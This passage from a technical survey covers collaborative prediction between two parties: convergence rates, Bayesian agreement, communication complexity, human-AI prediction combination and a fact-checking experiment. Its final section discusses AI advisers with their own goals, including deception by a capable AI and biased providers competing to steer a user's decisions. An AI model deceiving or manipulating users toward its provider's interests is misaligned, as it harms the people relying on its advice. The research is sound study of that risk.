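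Alice and Bob taking turns can be seen as a line with M = 2. For linear models on a fixed distribution, the excess error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/D, where D is the number of turns. This rate doesn't carry over to cases chosen by an adversary. In the bound for daily forecasts, the part that depends on the number of rounds, K, shrinks only as K^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. In the signal-and-noise example, Alice finds the exact answer on her second turn by predicting 2 × (Bob's prediction) − n − 1/2.

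With more parties, the line may have to be long. Bateni and colleagues construct examples in which the excess error stays above a fixed constant until the line has M² agents, where M is the number of agents it takes to see all the features. If M is ten, the line needs a hundred agents. The constant they prove is only about 0.00008, though, so the result is mainly about how the error scales.

In these examples, neighbouring agents see almost the same thing, so each can remove only a tiny part of the remaining error. The examples must also change with the length of the line. For any fixed distribution with finitely many features, the excess error eventually shrinks with every M agents by at least a constant factor that depends on the distribution, which is much faster than M²/D.

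## Perfect Bayesians, people and strategic AI systems as the two parties

Two perfect Bayesians who share a correct prior don't need the long records of past cases that learning algorithms need, because the prior already specifies how features and outcomes are related. Collina and colleagues prove that their guarantee for daily forecasts carries over to two such Bayesians discussing a single patient.

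### One conversation between Bayesians

Alice and Bob take turns for K rounds. Each states the expected outcome given their own features and everything said so far, rounded to a multiple of 1/m. The proof imagines that they do this for a long series of patients, each an independent draw from the prior:

1. Before rounding, Alice's prediction is the average outcome given everything she knows. No model of her features can have a lower expected squared error, even on only those cases where Bob said 0.4 and she answered 0.7. Her expected swap regret is therefore at most 1/m², which comes from the rounding.
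2. Over enough cases, her actual swap regret comes close to the expected value, as long as her class of models is not too complex. Bounded linear models are simple enough.
3. The theorem for daily forecasts then bounds the average error of the final predictions over the whole series.
4. As in the 2024 agreement paper, every conversation has the same distribution as the first, so this average is also the expected error of a single conversation.

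After K rounds, the expected error of the last prediction exceeds that of the best joint model by at most an amount proportional to w⁻¹(K^(−1/3)), where w is the margin function of the weak learning condition. For linear models with coefficients of norm at most C, the bound is proportional to C × K^(−1/6), the same slow rate as for daily forecasts. With C = 1 and ignoring constant factors, the bound takes 4,096 rounds to fall to 1/4, a guarantee that always predicting 1/2 already provides.

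The new result allows any prior, as long as it is correct and both parties share it, whereas Frongillo and colleagues had to assume that the parties' information consists of substitutes. Alice and Bob also don't need to choose a joint class. The same conversation competes with every suitable class at once, because a Bayesian has no expected swap regret against any of them. In the example of the two differing bits, though, the linear guarantee doesn't help, because the best linear model also predicts 1/2.

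### Short protocols that don't rely on agreement

Bedaywi and colleagues ask whether the parties can find a short, useful conversation if one exists. In their model, Alice and Bob each make one of n possible observations and send messages. A third agent, Charlie, then picks one of m actions, and all three receive the same reward. The communication complexity is the smallest number of bits with which some protocol can reach a given expected reward, even if that protocol is hard to find. For example, if Alice and Bob each observe a bit and the reward is 1 when Charlie correctly guesses whether the bits differ, two bits of communication are enough for a perfect score, but if Alice and Bob only exchange predictions, Charlie still has to guess.

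Bedaywi and colleagues prove that weak learning implies low communication complexity. Their version of weak learning requires that whenever every fixed action earns at least γ less than the maximum reward of 1, Alice or Bob alone has a policy that beats the best fixed action by at least w(γ). If they exchange recommended actions, the expected reward rises by at least w(γ) with each exchange until it reaches 1 − γ. With two actions, γ = 0.1 and w(γ) = 0.01, reaching that level takes at most 90 exchanges, or 180 bits, however many observations are possible. The converse is false, because the example of the two differing bits has low communication complexity but violates weak learning.

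This version of weak learning is more demanding than the one for linear models because it measures the parties against a perfect reward. So if the goal is the best action given all the information, low communication complexity is a weaker assumption than weak learning. The result that uses this assumption doesn't replace the linear theorem, which has a lower standard of success but needs no assumption about the prior.

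Agreement can also fail much more badly than in the two-bit example. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a random digit from 0 to 9, and Charlie must name the last digit of their sum. A correct answer earns 0.99, or 1 if the answer is 0. Each party considers all ten answers equally likely, so both recommend 0 and learn nothing from each other. The expected reward is then 0.1. Sending both digits would take eight bits and earn at least 0.99.

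In other games, the parties agree immediately but should keep talking. Suppose Alice and Bob receive whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are either equal or one apart, and Charlie must say which. Each pair of equal numbers is somewhat more likely than each pair of neighbours, but less than twice as likely. A party with 500 therefore recommends "different", because 500 has two possible neighbours. Only a party with 1 or 1,000, which have one neighbour each, recommends "equal". When both say "different", they rule out the two ends, and 2 and 999 become the new ends. If both numbers are near 500, neither party changes its recommendation for about 500 rounds.

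Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement "lasting" when no further exchange could change the recommended action. In this game, the expected time to reach lasting agreement grows in proportion to the number of observations. The numbers are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even, so two bits would have been enough. Exchanging probabilities instead of actions would be no faster, because every number away from the ends gives the same probability. The linear theorem still holds, but no linear model does much better than a constant guess.

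Bedaywi and colleagues' own protocol groups observations instead of using agreement. An algorithm sorts each party's observations into groups so that replacing rewards by their group averages barely changes the expected reward of any short protocol. Alice and Bob each report their group, and Charlie takes the best action for that combination. If c bits are enough for an expected reward of α, this protocol reaches α − δ with on the order of 2^c × min(m, 2^c)/δ² bits, where m is the number of actions. For c = 2, two actions and δ = 0.1, that is 800 bits, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can in general avoid this exponential growth in c when the reward must be perfect.

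The algorithm requires the full joint distribution and the reward for every combination of observations and actions. Its running time is polynomial in n, but even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible values. The learning protocols of Collina and colleagues require neither this list nor a known distribution. Bedaywi and colleagues call the two sets of Bayesian results incomparable, because performance is measured against the best possible action in one and against a chosen class of models in the other.

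### What the protocol would ask of a person

A doctor in the online protocol would need low conversation swap regret. If the doctor and the model both use ten possible values, the doctor must be accurate for 100 combinations of prediction and reply in every round. The doctor must do this for many rounds per patient, and wait a month to learn whether each patient returned. An algorithm can't easily make these predictions for the doctor, because it would need the doctor's observations, which are hard to encode.

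Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study a much simpler method, in which each party makes one prediction and a fixed formula combines them. They prove that this method has no general guarantee for yes-or-no decisions, even if everyone is calibrated. They call a formula reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the least accurate party. Every reliable formula follows the same party each time, except that it may follow another party who is completely certain.

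A small example shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob predict readmissions at two hospitals with 20 patients each:

| Alice | Bob | Patients | Readmitted at hospital 1 | Readmitted at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Both are calibrated at both hospitals, and each alone would classify 17 of the 20 patients correctly. Averaging their predictions, or following whoever is more confident, gives "yes" whenever they disagree. That is right for 16 patients at hospital 1 and 18 at hospital 2. Answering "no" when they disagree is right for 18 at hospital 1 and 16 at hospital 2. The predictions are the same at both hospitals, so nobody can tell from them which formula to use.

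The theorem doesn't hold for squared error, which Collina and colleagues use to score predictions. The average of two predictions never has a higher squared error than the worse of the two, though it may not improve on the better one.

Collina and colleagues say that their protocol avoids the theorem because the parties interact. In the hospital example, though, learning from past outcomes would be enough. At hospital 1, Bob would find that patients are never readmitted when Alice says 0.9 and his own evidence suggests 0.2, and a formula fitted to past outcomes would work just as well. Peng and colleagues likewise conclude that guarantees require either independent predictions or knowledge of how the parties' predictions and the outcomes are related. Interaction matters more in the signal-and-noise example, where no formula for combining the best individual predictions works, even one fitted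 to past outcomes.

### How people respond to AI predictions

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment to test how people use AI predictions. Participants judged whether statements were true or false and earned rewards for accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people were right for each probability they saw. They used the results to predict accuracy under five designs, which differed in what people saw and whether the AI decided some cases by itself. In the second stage, they tested all five designs, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

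People gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often by following it. At least 7.7 percent of their wrong answers came from errors in updating their beliefs. The main cause was overconfidence in their own judgement, since they responded to the AI's predictions about as strongly as they should have. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their own information.

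Conversation calibration rules out trusting one's own hunches too much. Suppose the AI gives each of many statements a 95 percent chance of being true, and participants with weak hunches to the contrary answer 60 percent. If they trust those hunches too much, more than 60 percent of the statements will be true.

The best design let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, together with the AI's prediction. Leaving out the prediction made almost no difference. When people had to decide every case, the AI's predictions clearly helped them, and a signal with only three levels worked about as well as the exact probability.

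The AI in the experiment gave advice but never revised its prediction after hearing from the person, so the experiment didn't test repeated exchange. But Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of an ideal combination of the AI's predictions and people's stated probabilities. The best design came close to it, so letting people reply to the AI would have added little. That may not hold in medicine, where a doctor can observe things the model can't. In fact-checking, the human contribution also shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still give people a substantial share of cases but would be barely more accurate than full automation.

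### When the AI has its own goals

So far, both parties have wanted accurate predictions. *Collaborative Prediction* assumes honest participation, and Collina and colleagues name deception by a capable AI as an unsolved risk. Their online protocol offers some protection because Alice's algorithm has low conversation swap regret whatever Bob says. If she speaks last, his lies can't raise her long-run average error much above that of the best model on her own features. They can still stop her from learning anything from him, and a low average error doesn't rule out rare but serious mistakes.

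*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies AI providers that want to influence what a user, Alice, does. She must choose an action whose value depends on an unknown outcome. Several AI systems have the same information about the outcome, but each has its own utility function over her actions and the outcome. Their providers all commit to conversation rules at the same time, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. Alice sees the rules, talks to each system privately and then acts. The results concern Nash equilibria, in which no provider can gain by changing only its own rule.

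The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of Alice's utility for every action and outcome. For example, suppose Alice is a doctor whose utility is her patient's health, and three drug companies each supply her with a medical model. Each model's utility is the patient's health, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its own company's drug. If every treatment uses exactly one of the three drugs, the average of the three utilities is the patient's health plus 0.1. The assumption allows for a constant, which doesn't affect which treatment is best, so ε is 0 even though every model is biased.

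Suppose also that a perfectly aligned AI could tell Alice her best action. Then in every Nash equilibrium, her expected utility is at most 2ε below what she would get from that AI. To prove this, suppose one provider switched to the aligned AI's rule. Alice would learn her best action, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. No provider gains from switching in equilibrium, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise. This average is within ε of Alice's utility, up to the constant, so she could gain at most 2ε.

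Several biased sources are not enough if they don't compete. In an example from the paper, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor prefers convictions and the defence lawyer prefers acquittals, but their utilities add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just enough to persuade the judge to acquit. The judge then earns 5/3 on average instead of 2. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could double his expected utility by revealing who is guilty.

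Collina and colleagues also prove two variants:

- If Alice tests the systems and then uses only the best one, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, even if that AI couldn't tell her the best action. Any provider could win her over by adopting the aligned rule.
- If Alice honestly reports her beliefs and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best, the guarantee relies on the agreement theorems and information substitutes. It has additional error terms that shrink as conversations get longer, but very slowly. With three actions and a 5 percent chance that a conversation fails to reach agreement, bringing just one of these terms down to 0.1 takes about 10^16 rounds.

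If each provider aims for Alice's utility but misses by independent random errors, the errors average out, so the main assumption is likely to hold when there are enough providers. For ten actions, ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula requires 415 systems for a 95 percent chance that it holds. Fewer may be enough with better weights, but real AI systems share data and training methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

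Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by giving a language model 100 differently worded prompts and treating each version as a separate AI. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, they compared these versions with the same model under the original prompt, which stood in for a human. The best weighted average had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version. For average human film ratings, the reduction was about 71 percent. In opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than any single model did, when the weights didn't have to add up to 1.

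These tests measure average error, while the assumption as stated limits the error for every action and outcome. The error can also remain substantial after a large reduction. In separate simulations with up to six providers, Alice's utility in equilibrium was never below the theoretical bound, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably.

Unlike the learning protocols, the theory assumes a shared prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning. It also assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be hard to compute even in simpler games, and it doesn't cover providers that coordinate. The commitment assumption fits models with fixed weights, but Collina and colleagues expect it to fit less well as AI agents keep more memory and adapt between conversations.
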